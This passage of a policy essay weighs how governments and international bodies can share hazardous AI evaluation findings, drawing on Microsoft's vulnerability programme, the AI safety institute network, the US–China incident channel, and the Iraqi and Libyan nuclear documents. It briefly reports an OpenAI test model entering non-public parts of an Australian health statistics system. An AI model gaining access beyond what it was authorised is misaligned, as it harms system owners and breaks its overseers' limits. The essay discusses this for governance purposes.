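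This tiered disclosure let Microsoft keep its Chinese members. But a general description six hours early is not much better than what everyone gets with the patch, so customers who rely on a Chinese security product may wait longer for protection.

Specialists disagree about whether Chinese companies belong in the programme. Dakota Cary of the American security firm SentinelOne said Microsoft had to choose between protecting users in China and keeping the information from attackers, and he called the restriction a "fantastic change". Adam Kozy, who runs a consultancy on Chinese cybersecurity, thought Chinese partners were still good to have because they give the United States a better view of what China can do, but he complained that there was little oversight of which partners behave responsibly.

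### Whom China's reporting rule binds

The law behind Microsoft's restriction dates from July 2021, when China's internet regulator, its industry ministry and its public security ministry issued a joint regulation on software and hardware flaws. It took effect that September. Duan and Xie, in *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, set out what it requires of different groups:

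- Companies that provide hardware or software must report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days of learning of them.
- Network operators must check and repair flaws in their own systems, but Duan and Xie list no duty to report them to the ministry.
- People and organisations that look for, collect or publish flaws must not publish them before the maker has acted. If they think earlier publication is necessary, they have to consult the maker and report to the two ministries. They may not give undisclosed flaws to anyone abroad except the maker.
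- The rule encourages everyone else to report flaws to the maker and to government databases, but it does not require them to.

Other accounts describe a broader duty. Claims Journal writes that any company or researcher who finds a flaw must report it within 48 hours. USCC's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), from a commission that advises the US Congress, also says the duty covers researchers. The narrower reading, that providers must report flaws in their own products, has better support, including from Mok (2021), *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*.

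On that reading, a Chinese antivirus company that heard about the SharePoint flaw from Microsoft did not have to report it, because SharePoint was not its product. Only Microsoft could have been required to report the flaw, and only if the rule covers foreign companies that sell software in China.

Chinese members may have had other reasons to pass the information on. The Wire China found that 12 of the 19 were official "technical support units" for a flaw database run by the Ministry of State Security, China's foreign intelligence service. Ten were in the top tier, whose units submit at least 20 flaws a year, including three critical ones. The USCC claims that the ministry conducts espionage using flaws submitted to the government. A signed promise might therefore not reassure Microsoft, though none of this proves that a member passed on the SharePoint details.

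Microsoft's restriction applies to every member located in a country with a reporting law, so Microsoft does not have to determine whether the law binds a particular company.

### Experts whom their state can compel

An international committee would face the same problem with its individual experts. Suppose a committee shows its members an unpatched flaw in a widely used program, and a Chinese expert has promised to keep it confidential. If she teaches at a university and has no other role in the software industry, the 2021 rule encourages but does not require her to report the flaw. If she works for the company that makes the program, the company must report the flaw within two days of learning about it. She could then keep her promise only by hiding the flaw from her employer, which needs to know about it to write a patch.

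The rule could also limit what she contributes. If she herself finds a flaw in an American product, she is allowed to tell its maker but not a committee abroad.

Most dangerous-capability findings fall outside this rule because they are not flaws in a product. A company cannot patch a model's success rate on a biology test, for example. A prompt that gets past a model's safeguards is a harder case, and officials might decide that it counts as a flaw.

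But governments have broader powers. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to assist state intelligence work. American courts can order people to testify or hand over documents, and British ministers can require telecommunications companies to help with surveillance and keep it secret. A Chinese official would therefore have some reason to doubt an American expert's promise as well.

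Vetting can exclude careless or dishonest people, but it cannot remove this risk, because an honest expert may still receive a lawful order, perhaps with a ban on telling anyone about it. The committee could probably do no more than remove her, whereas her government could imprison her.

The committee could ask candidates about their reporting duties, as Microsoft now does, though that would not reveal an order they receive later. It could also let experts read documents only in a secure room, which would prevent them from taking copies home, but they could still be questioned about what they remember. The surest protection is to keep hazardous detail away from anyone whose government should not have it, which is close to what Microsoft chose.

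### What carries over to a treaty body

Microsoft's experience is limited evidence about a committee of ten or twenty experts. The programme vetted companies, where many employees might see the material, and it did not ask about reporting laws until recently. It also had far more members who could leak. Between its launch in October 2008 and the SharePoint attacks, Microsoft issued about 200 monthly rounds of patches. The public record contains one confirmed breach by a Chinese member and two later episodes of suspected leaking. Most rounds may have passed safely, although some leaks may have gone unnoticed.

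A treaty body would find it harder to respond as Microsoft did. Microsoft's *MAPP Criteria* reserves membership decisions to the company's "sole discretion", so Microsoft could restrict a group of members within weeks without asking them. States in a treaty would probably resist a lower status, and might be able to block it or threaten to leave. But a holder that distrusts some members can still send the body only the aggregate result, without a change to the body's rules.

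A treaty also has an advantage over a commercial contract because it can bind governments. Microsoft's non-disclosure agreement binds a Chinese company but places no duty on the Chinese state. In a treaty, states could promise not to question their experts about confidential work. The UN's 1946 convention on privileges and immunities, which protects the papers of experts on UN missions, is a partial precedent. Such a promise would be hard to enforce, since a private conversation between an expert and an intelligence officer leaves little evidence.

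The harm from a leak could also last much longer. Microsoft needs to keep most of these details secret only until it has released a patch and customers have installed it. Information that helps someone make a biological weapon may remain dangerous for decades, and no patch can fix that. A committee that handled it would need much stronger safeguards against leaks than Microsoft's programme had.

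## The network of AI safety institutes and the US–China channel

Microsoft's programme had many members, some of them from a rival state, so its suspected leaks cannot show whether the number of members or the rivalry made it risky. Two newer arrangements each have only one of these features. The international network of AI safety institutes began with ten friendly members and without China. The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China announced in September 2026 has only two members, each the other's main rival. If rivalry is the main obstacle to sharing, the network should receive much more than the channel. If the number of recipients matters more, sharing a secret should be easier between the channel's two governments than among the network's ten.

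### What the institutes would share with one another

The institutes first met as a network in San Francisco in 2024. According to Thurnherr, they committed to sharing research findings, results from domestic evaluations, ways of interpreting tests, and technical tools "as appropriate". This wording lets each institute keep a weapons-related result to itself or share it with a single ally. Britain and the United States have the most such decisions to make, because they are home to frontier developers and their institutes see more of what those companies know. The American institute is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

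Thurnherr, who wrote her proposal for these two institutes, sees good reasons for them to share. Common standards would spare developers from conflicting demands and give them less reason to move to the country with the weakest rules. Openness would make the institutes more credible, and partners who see early research could build on it instead of repeating it.

She then asks two questions about any information that would be useful to share. Does it include sensitive material that belongs to a company? And could it advance AI capabilities or endanger national security if it leaked? If the answer to both is clearly no, the institute should share it. A clear yes to either is enough to keep it from the network for now, and less certain cases need individual decisions. She sorts the main kinds of information as follows:

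| Decision | Information |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Lessons from running an institute; standards for evaluation and risk management; testing software; definitions of an AI incident |
| Decide case by case | Early research results; risk estimates and forecasts; detailed evaluation methods; test results, once the model has been released |
| Withhold from the network | Test results before the model's release; access to unreleased models; developers' trade secrets; detailed reports of cyber incidents at developers |

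One reason for an institute to withhold results before release is to keep developers' trust. A company that learns its results have gone to ten governments may fear a leak to its competitors. If no law compels it to cooperate, it can stop telling the institute anything, and the institute may not know what to ask for. This worry would exist even if China were not involved, since a competitor can be based in a friendly country.

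It still applies in the United States. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis of the obstacles to US–China talks on AI, describes all of CAISI's arrangements with developers as voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to their most capable models before release, but does not require it. Thurnherr expects institutes would have less reason to protect the relationship if they gained the power to demand information.

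Her other reason is that early results could help a geopolitical competitor reduce the British or American lead. So rivalry affects what the network receives even though the main rival is not a member. Her exception for particular allies suggests that a smaller, more trusted group can receive information that a network of ten friendly institutes cannot.

The two reasons do not apply equally to every finding. Relaxing the rule once a model is released makes sense for a commercial secret, which loses much of its value at launch. But details that would help someone make a biological weapon are no safer after the launch. Thurnherr acknowledges that her categories are broad and that results on one topic may be much more sensitive than results on another. For her scheme to work sensibly for a biology result, an institute would first have to separate the score from the hazardous details.

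She also mentions a drawback of sharing unrelated to secrecy. If every institute relies on the same results and methods, nobody may notice a mistake in them. Some duplicated testing is therefore useful, even among allies.

### When the presence of a rival changes the decision

Neither of Thurnherr's questions concerns who belongs to the network. The information she would share by default should be almost as safe in a body that includes China as in one that doesn't. For example, UK AISI's testing software, Inspect, is open source, so Chinese researchers can already use it whether or not China is a member. Results on unreleased models are far more sensitive, and excluding a rival is not enough to make sharing them acceptable.

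Membership matters most for the cases in between. Suppose that sharing a result would bring its holder a benefit *B*, and that the holder would suffer a harm *H* if the result reached a rival. If a friendly body has a chance *q* of leaking the result to that rival, sharing is worthwhile when

*B* > *qH*

If the rival is a member and receives everything, *q* is 1 and the benefit has to exceed the full harm. If the rival is excluded and ten recipients each have a 1% chance of leaking, *q* is about 0.1 and the benefit has to exceed only a tenth of the harm. The rival's membership therefore changes the decision only for results whose benefit lies between those two thresholds. An evaluation standard does so little harm that both bodies can receive it. A working technique for drawing out a weapons capability may do more than ten times as much harm as good, in which case neither body should receive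 it.

This calculation leaves out the risk that a developer will stop cooperating, which could rule out sharing with either body. It also assumes that the benefit is the same whoever receives the information, but sometimes the holder benefits most from informing its rival. The US–China incident channel depends on this possibility.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's visit to Washington, Roytburg reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) that a first session had taken place by 24 September.

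At the end of that visit, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a separate channel for incidents, but neither promised to share test results. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), the dialogue is for exchanging views on AI's risks and benefits, and the next exchange is due in November. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the White House used almost the same words but called the technology "super intelligence".

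Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, was more specific on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that he described the channel as a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents. These practices are close to the evaluation standards that Thurnherr would give the friendly network by default. If Bessent is right, China may receive much the same basic material on testing as America's partners.

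That is only what the American side expected. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary did not mention testing before release. A week after Bessent spoke, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what either government should do after an alert.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account of their talks promised greater cooperation on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. The next day Trump said that the two would create "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he gave no details of what these would be or when negotiations would start.

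Bessent added that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks included this. The promise also concerns the use of weapons and does not cover sharing findings.

The two countries remained suspicious of each other in the meantime. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports Bessent's view that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The plan for a channel is therefore evidence that strong rivals may agree to warn each other, but it does not yet show that they will do so when a warning is embarrassing.

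### What an alert would have to contain

In June 2026, during internal training and testing, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual records. The channel might be used if the next such model entered a Chinese health ministry's system instead.

Specialists give different accounts of when Washington should send an alert. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country, which would include the imagined incident. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. A break-in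 that damaged nothing probably would not meet that standard.

A low threshold would produce many alerts and reveal more about each side's models. A high one might leave Beijing to discover the intrusion by itself and conclude that the American government had ordered it. Christopher LaRoche, in a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, also warns that without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical accident for an attack. The institutes' network could help, since Thurnherr would share definitions of an AI incident with its members by default, and those definitions would contain nothing the members need to hide from China.

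To prevent a misunderstanding, the alert would have to state which system was affected, when the intrusion happened, that a test had gone wrong, and whether anyone had stopped it. This would disclose a capability, but the ministry's own records might already show much of it, and the United States would gain more from avoiding a crisis than from concealing the rest.

The ministry would also want to know how the model got in. If it used an unrepaired flaw in the ministry's software, that information is hazardous detail, but the ministry needs it to repair the flaw. An American government might still refuse to explain it, especially if its own agencies ran the same software. In that case, the software's maker could receive the details first, as is usual when someone reports a flaw.

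Beijing would have another reason for doubt, because a government that had ordered an intrusion could also blame a runaway model. Simply stating that the incident was an accident might not convince anyone, so the alert would probably need evidence that the Chinese side could compare with its own records. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

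None of this would justify sending China the complete results of a biological weapons test. A rival's ignorance of such results does not usually create a risk of sudden retaliation. Sharing a headline judgement might still help both governments guard against terrorists, but the government sharing it would have more time to decide what to include.

Written advice on testing AI models may be like the early nuclear weapon locks that the United States shared with the Soviet Union, because both can be explained without revealing anything dangerous. A complete evaluation of whether a model can help build weapons is harder to separate from the capability it measures.

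Asia Society reports that Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration are sharing the method behind their filter for dangerous nuclear questions with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, a group of companies. Offering the method to Chinese developers would be a much bigger step. They could use it to make their own models safer. But anyone with a working copy of the filter might also search for questions it fails to catch, so an institute would have to check how much of the method it could safely explain.

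### Why willing governments may still fail to share

Even if Washington and Beijing want to exchange information, they may lack suitable people to do it. Asia Society, in an analysis that predates the September agreement, calls this an "expertise-authority gap". The organisations that know how to test models have little power, while those with power often cannot test them.

CAISI is the American government's largest source of expertise in testing advanced models, but it cannot decide whether a company may release one. In June 2026, officials reportedly told it to pause publication of its evaluations while the government implemented the new executive order. The Treasury has a leading role in the US–China talks because they grew out of trade negotiations that Bessent ran, but it has few staff to spare and has not traditionally been important in AI. The National Security Agency has both technical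 skill and influence, but an intelligence agency is an awkward choice for early talks with China.

The June order's test for deciding which models need special attention is classified, because the threshold could reveal something about American cyber operations. If an American official told Chinese officials only that a model had crossed the threshold, they would not know what that meant. Explaining the threshold might reveal more than the finding itself.

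China has no direct counterpart to CAISI. Its AI Safety and Development Association is a network of existing institutions. Several members test models, but the association itself does not. One member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on a US trade blacklist, which would complicate its participation. China's foreign ministry can negotiate, but it cannot direct the security and industrial agencies that an agreement would bind.

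The two sides may also disagree about what an honest exchange requires. Some Chinese researchers argue that they cannot properly assess a model's safety without access to it. In Washington, this can sound like an attempt to obtain American technology. Sharing a written description of test methods would avoid giving access, but the Chinese researchers could then object that they couldn't check the results.

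Asia Society's explanation has limits. The organization accepts that mistrust and competition remain fundamental, and a government that badly wanted the talks to succeed could give its testing experts more authority. The institutions may therefore be weak partly because neither side has made the exchange a priority. But their weakness is also an obstacle in itself, because training a channel's staff and settling its thresholds takes longer than agreeing to create it.

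Triolo would start with a system in each country for companies to report incidents to their own government, which he thinks is necessary before either government can warn the other. Otherwise an American official might learn of a serious incident from the Chinese side.

### Which subjects rivals might manage to discuss

Before the September summit, Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, asked two groups of experts what the governments could usefully discuss. One group was seven former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China, and the other was six people who worked on AI safety or took part in unofficial dialogues. They rated twelve topics for importance and the chance of progress.

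The former officials gave only nuclear risk and the use of AI to repair flaws in open-source software a better than even chance. When Kimmel combined the ratings for importance and feasibility, the leading topics also included AI help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, biosecurity controls on models, and risks from non-state actors. The poll had only thirteen respondents, mostly from Kimmel's own contacts, so it is weak evidence about what governments will do. It is interesting mainly because weapons, the subject on which sharing seems most dangerous, ranked among the more promising topics.

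This is probably because both governments would lose if terrorists obtained such weapons. Asia Society makes a similar point and considers biological and nuclear risks easier to discuss than cyber capabilities, which each side may use against the other. A warning that models can now help novices make such weapons could serve this shared interest, but sharing the tasks and answers behind it would not, because a state could use them too.

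Common interests may not be enough to keep the United States and China talking in a crisis. During the 2023 dispute over a Chinese spy balloon, the American defence secretary tried to call his counterpart on a telephone link built for such occasions, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. China had also suspended several dialogues in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Asia Society adds that the first US–China talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, did not continue after the change of American administration.

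A channel between two rivals has fewer people who can leak a secret than a network of ten institutes, but these failures show that either side can close it by refusing to answer. A body with other members could still pass on a headline warning if Washington and Beijing stopped speaking to each other. Both governments would have to trust that body, but it would not need to learn how to reproduce the danger.

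## Nuclear weapon documents from Iraq and Libya

Two international bodies whose members include rival states have had to handle documents about building nuclear weapons. In December 2002, the UN Security Council distributed an Iraqi weapons declaration in two versions, a full one for some members and an edited one for the rest. In early 2004, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors nuclear material and includes most of the world's states, let only two experts examine weapon drawings that Libya had given up.

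### Two versions of the Iraqi declaration

The Security Council had ordered Iraq to declare all its weapons programmes. Iraq handed over the documents in Baghdad on 7 December 2002, according to a statement from the IAEA (2002) and UNMOVIC, the UN commission that was inspecting Iraq for chemical and biological weapons and missiles. The declaration had 11,807 pages, 352 pages of supplements and some computer disks. The Los Angeles Times' *Few to See Full Iraqi Report* reports that a UN official carried it to Cyprus and then to Vienna, where the IAEA collected about 2,100 pages on nuclear matters. The rest reached New York on 8 December.

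Much of the declaration was harmless. Amir al-Saadi, an Iraqi presidential adviser, said Iraq had to list every site that could conceivably help to make weapons, including breweries, canneries and sewage works. But he also said it had complete documentation, "from design to all the other things", for an atomic bomb it never finished.

Reuters' *U.N. Security Council Members Decide to Delay Distribution of Iraq's Mammoth Declaration* (2002) reported that the Council's members first decided to delay distributing Iraq's declaration. Late on 8 December they agreed instead that the five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) would receive full copies. Linzer, of the Associated Press, reported that the United States took the Council's only copy to Washington the next day to duplicate it for the other four. The ten elected members, among them Norway, Ireland, Mexico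 and Syria, had to wait for their copies until the inspectors had removed the sensitive parts.

Colombia, which held the Council's presidency, officially explained that the full text would go to members with the expertise to assess the risks of proliferation, according to UN News' *Security Council decides to release Iraqi arms declaration to some members* (2002). All five permanent members had nuclear weapons, so they could learn little from Iraq's unfinished design. Jonathan Tucker, a former inspector, warned that the names of Iraq's suppliers could be a road map for other countries that wanted the technology, but the Los Angeles Times noted that the five presumably had those names already.

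This reason explains why the five could safely have the full text, but not why they needed it before the inspectors had finished. That was probably political. Several Council members, including the United States, had pressed Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, for the nuclear documents, and he had resisted because he feared a leak.

The inspectors finished the edited version about nine days later. Dawn reported that the elected members received it late on Tuesday 17 December, but RFE/RL (2002) gave the date as the 18th. The permanent members received it too, so all fifteen at least had a common text to discuss. The Council was due to hear the inspectors' first assessment on 19 December, which left the elected members two days at most. At two minutes a page, one person would need 100 hours to read its 3,000 pages. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan said it was important that all members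 had the text before the meeting, but he expected the real analysis to come later, according to UN News' *Edited version of Iraq's weapons declaration prepared for all Security Council members* (2002).

The edited version was a quarter of the length of the original. Most of the 9,000 missing pages must have come from the non-nuclear parts, which UNMOVIC edited, because the whole nuclear part had only about 2,100 pages and the IAEA described its own cuts as minimal. The published figures do not show how many of the pages UNMOVIC removed were dangerous and how many were just long lists of factories.

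Two-thirds of the Council's members never officially received the full declaration. The first premise of the argument against universal bodies, that all members see whatever a body receives, was therefore false in this case.

### What the elected members could judge

Syria objected openly. Its ambassador, Mikhail Wehbe, attended the meeting on 19 December but refused to take part, because the ten elected members did not have the full text and so could not evaluate it. UN News' *Security Council decides to hold further talks on Iraqi arms dossier* (2002) also quotes the British ambassador, who had the full text, as saying there was "no doubt" that Iraq had left things out. Wehbe was not neutral, and insisted the same day that Iraq had cooperated fully with the inspectors. But his objection was sound, because a reader who finds something missing from an edited copy cannot tell whether Iraq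 omitted it or the editors cut it.

That mattered because the dispute was largely about omissions. Richard Butler, a former chief inspector, said inspectors would look for "what Iraq has not said". The elected members could not look for omissions themselves, so they had to trust either the inspectors or the permanent members.

The inspectors gave them a good deal of help. The IAEA's *Preliminary Analysis of the Nuclear-Related "Currently Accurate, Full and Complete Declaration"*, a briefing for the whole Council, first listed what the agency had cut:

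- information about weapons technology;
- accounts of Iraq's attempts to develop that technology or the equipment for making bomb material;
- anything that would serve as a "shopping list" of sensitive equipment or a guide to where to buy it.

The IAEA then told all fifteen members that Iraq's account of its nuclear programme before 1991 had not changed in substance since its previous declaration in 1998. It also said the new nuclear declaration did not mention Iraq's failed attempts to import aluminium tubes, which Iraq said were for rockets, or address published reports that Iraq had tried to import uranium. The main open question was whether Iraq had resumed any nuclear work since 1998. The agency's 68 inspections so far had found no evidence that it had, but the agency was still waiting for environmental sample results.

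None of this would help anyone build a bomb. The nuclear pages that were cut mostly concerned Iraq's old weapons programme, while the Council was arguing about whether Iraq had a current one. Late delivery and dependence on other people's reading of the documents probably hindered the elected members more on that question than the missing nuclear pages did.

Full access did not guarantee a better judgement either. The United States had the whole declaration and its own intelligence, and in March 2003 it invaded Iraq, partly on the claim that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, writes that the IAEA's inspectors had found no such revival and that a large American investigation after the invasion confirmed almost all their findings. Kelley had been deputy leader of the IAEA's Iraq team and so has a reputation to defend, but the confirmation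 came from the government that had disagreed with him.

### The Libyan drawings

In December 2003, Libya revealed that it had a complete set of drawings for a nuclear device, which it had received from Pakistan. Kelley notes that Western intelligence agencies had not known about them. Libya claimed that it had never looked at the drawings or made plans from them.

The IAEA put the drawings under its seal, which shows whether anyone has opened a container. Its spokesman announced this publicly, as CBS News' *Libya Gives Up Nuclear Weapons Pix* reported, so every country learned that the drawings existed. Two inspectors, one French and one American (Kelley), then had one day to study them. Both were trained nuclear weapon engineers with clearance from their own governments.

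The inspectors had to come from a nuclear-armed state because of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, the permanent members of the Security Council. It forbids them to help any other state make nuclear weapons and forbids the other members to seek or receive such help. An inspector from Norway or Japan, however trustworthy, would have learned something the treaty was meant to keep from her country.

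The IAEA did not want to keep the drawings because it had no procedures for protecting them. Kelley illustrates the risk with a case from the UN's earlier work in Iraq. When Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected to Jordan in 1995, UN inspectors brought an interpreter to help question him. The defector told them to remove the interpreter, who he said worked for him.

The inspectors instead handed the drawings to the United States and Britain, although the IAEA still owned them. Even the American mission to the IAEA in Vienna lacked authorisation to handle weapon designs, so the drawings had to go to the US Department of Energy. The Taipei Times (2004) reported that they were in the United States under IAEA seal by mid-February 2004.

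The two inspectors used what they had seen to work out which machines and factories Libya would need to make the device. They then visited about 20 sites and concluded that Libya's claim to have done no actual weapons work was largely true. A later IAEA report to its 35-member Board of Governors listed the sites they had visited. The Board could safely read this list, although the inspectors had used hazardous detail to produce it.

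The IAEA also gave the Board its main conclusion, reporting on 20 February 2004 that Libya had broken its obligations to declare nuclear material and had received documents on how to design and make a nuclear weapon. In August the agency found Libya's declarations broadly consistent with its own evidence, but Dawn's *Probe into Libya's N-plan not over* (2004) reports that the agency still had to verify that Libya had not passed the design on. That was probably the most important question for other governments, and they could understand it without seeing the design.

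Secrecy rules prevented the inspectors from telling the wider membership whether the drawings were accurate. They could say only that the drawings showed components arranged in a way consistent with a nuclear weapon, and that the IAEA was not in a position to determine whether the device would work. Anyone with another copy of the drawings could have learned from a clearer verdict whether they were worth using.

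Under this arrangement, hardly anyone could check the two inspectors' conclusions, and Kelley complains that the IAEA left their work largely undocumented. He believes the lack of a clear final public report encouraged speculation. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, a later IAEA report cleared Libya but also described more sophisticated design information than the agency had previously known about, so the first assessment was incomplete.

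The choice of inspectors could also have raised doubts, since both came from Western nuclear powers. Diplomats and experts told the Taipei Times that the design had probably come from China originally. If so, a Chinese inspector would have been safer to show the drawings to, having very little to learn from them, but might have had a motive to play down where they came from.

### Why Russia could see what Norway could not

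In both cases, access depended on what a recipient already knew. The Security Council gave Russia and China, two rivals of the United States, a text that it withheld from Norway, an American ally. The United States did not trust Russia more than Norway, and many people believed that Russia had helped Iraq evade earlier inspections, according to the Los Angeles Times. But Russia had been building nuclear weapons since the 1940s, so an unfinished Iraqi design would not improve them.

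The harm from sharing a document is the difference between what the recipient can do with it and without it. For Russia this difference was close to zero, so even a small benefit could justify giving it the declaration. The harm was larger for Norway, which was unlikely to build a bomb but had no experience of guarding such secrets, so each additional copy there increased the risk of theft. The third premise of the argument against universal bodies, that a dangerous finding would help a rival, was therefore mostly false for the rivals who received the Iraqi design.

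The rule also reduced the risk that a state would compel its experts to reveal what they had seen. If the French government had questioned its inspector about the Libyan drawings, it would have learned little about making weapons.

However, nuclear status was only an approximate measure of what a country knew. The Iraqi declaration also covered chemical and biological weapons, and having nuclear weapons does not prove that a country knows about those. Pakistan had nuclear weapons and had supplied the Libyan drawings, but a Pakistani inspector would not have qualified to see them because the treaty does not recognise Pakistan as a nuclear-weapon state. Russia and China were recognised, but there is no public evidence that either saw the drawings.

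The secrets also belonged to Iraq and Libya, which were giving them up under pressure. When the United States copied the declaration for Russia, it revealed nothing about American weapons. By contrast, sharing an American finding about an American AI model would show Russia what the model can do, even if Russia learned nothing about how to build a weapon. The principle of prior knowledge addresses proliferation but not the disclosure of capabilities.

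### American law on Restricted Data

American law contains a similar principle. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines "Restricted Data" as information about designing, making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. Kelley calls such information "born classified", meaning it is secret from the moment someone creates it. Most other classified information in the United States becomes secret only when an official decides to classify it.

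The restrictions apply to allies too. The 1946 version of the Act stopped the United States from sharing weapon information even with Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the first atomic bomb. Congress relaxed this in 1958, and the government can now share weapon design information with an ally that has already made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons. The two countries need a formal agreement, and the president must find that sharing does not create an unreasonable security risk. Britain qualified in 1958. Other allies can receive some information for defence planning and training, but not important details of how the nuclear parts of a weapon work.

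The United States can therefore legally share its nuclear weapon designs only with a country that is friendly and already knows about weapon design. Norway meets only the first condition and Russia only the second. The same restriction would presumably apply to an AI model's answers about weapon design once government specialists had marked them right or wrong. A group of AI safety institutes from friendly countries could then receive the marked answers only if every member had the necessary agreement with Washington.

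### What the nuclear tests of Claude made public

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) worked under these rules when it tested Anthropic's models. The pilot moved from Claude 3 Sonnet to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run until February 2025. Axios reported that Anthropic did not publish the findings because they were sensitive, but planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations. The public did not receive even an overall judgement on whether the models could help someone make a nuclear weapon.

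Anthropic published results for the filter it built from the NNSA's list of warning signs. It announced the filter on 21 August 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). The NNSA couldn't share its secrets and Anthropic couldn't share its users' conversations, so they tested the filter on invented prompts. The NNSA supplied examples, Anthropic used them to generate the test set, and the NNSA checked whether the filter had sorted the prompts correctly.

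Unlike the NNSA's specialists, Anthropic's staff did not know how to make nuclear weapons, so the government gave the company only what it needed to build the filter. Anthropic was in much the same position as Norway on the Security Council, even though Anthropic is an American company working with its own government.

Outsiders can estimate the share of dangerous prompts in the test set from the published scores. Besides the 94.8% detection rate with no false alarms, Anthropic reports an overall accuracy of 96.2%. Since there were no false alarms, all the errors were missed dangerous prompts. They made up 3.8% of the whole set and 5.2% of the dangerous prompts, so about 73% of the set must have been dangerous (3.8/5.2). FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the set had more than 300 prompts. If it had 300, only about 80 were harmless.

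That is a small sample for estimating how often the filter raises false alarms. With no errors in 80 attempts, the true rate could still be nearly 4%. Even a much lower rate would matter, because dangerous conversations are rare. Suppose only 10 of 10,000 conversations about nuclear topics are dangerous. A filter with a false alarm rate of 1% would flag about 100 harmless conversations along with nine or ten dangerous ones. Anthropic found that the filter raised false alarms in real use, for instance when people discussed news from the Middle East. A further step that reviews several flagged conversations together corrected these false alarms.

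The scores do not show whether the filter is needed. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, argues that it is pointless if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. A defender could reply that a model might still help by combining public information, or by explaining it to someone who could not otherwise follow it. The NNSA's findings about the models themselves would help to settle this, but they are not public. There is also no sign that such findings have since become routine. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 mentions tests on chemical and biological weapons, automated research and misalignment, but none on nuclear weapons.

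The NNSA could probably publish more without revealing Restricted Data, including whether a model gave significant help, how many specialists tested it and for how long, and what share of its answers were useful to a weapon maker. A total score does not show which answers were right. Publishing a particular answer with its score would be dangerous because it would confirm that a piece of weapon information is correct, which Kelley and his French colleague had to avoid doing. Whether the overall verdict is secret depends on the government's classification rules, which may be stricter than the danger requires.

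### Whether AI findings allow the same line

The Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, so it is easy to tell which states belong to the nuclear group. No treaty identifies the states that already have a dangerous AI capability, and such a treaty would be difficult to write, for reasons that depend on the type of finding.

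For nuclear findings, a universal body could use the existing distinction between the five recognised nuclear-weapon states and other states. If a model explained part of a weapon design, Russian and Chinese weapon scientists would probably learn nothing from the transcript, so they could sit on a restricted technical committee with colleagues from the other three recognised states. American law would still be an obstacle if American officials had graded the model's answers.

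No such group exists for biological and chemical findings, because the treaties on those weapons ban them for every member. A government that asked to see hazardous detail by saying it already knew how to make a biological weapon would raise suspicion that it had broken the ban. Many countries have experts on dangerous diseases for defensive reasons, but nobody has agreed on how much of that expertise a country would need to qualify.

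Prior knowledge can even make a recipient more dangerous. Another weapon design adds little to what a nuclear-armed state can do, but a state with skilled hackers gains a great deal from an unpatched flaw it has not yet found. The same may be true of a technique for drawing a dangerous capability out of a model, which a country with strong models of its own could use at once. A country without them would have to start with a model it can download.

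Any line drawn between countries would also soon be out of date. The treaty's list of nuclear-weapon states has had the same five places for more than half a century, but the best AI models are only months ahead of their closest followers. A finding that would help most governments in January might help none of them by autumn, once anyone can download a model with the same capability. For some AI findings, a review date may therefore be more useful than a list of countries.

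States might prove what they already know by submitting a comparable finding. A body could then show the details of one country's test only to countries that had reported a similar result. But countries would have to disclose a capability to qualify, and those that wanted access would have a reason to develop the capability or exaggerate what their models can do.

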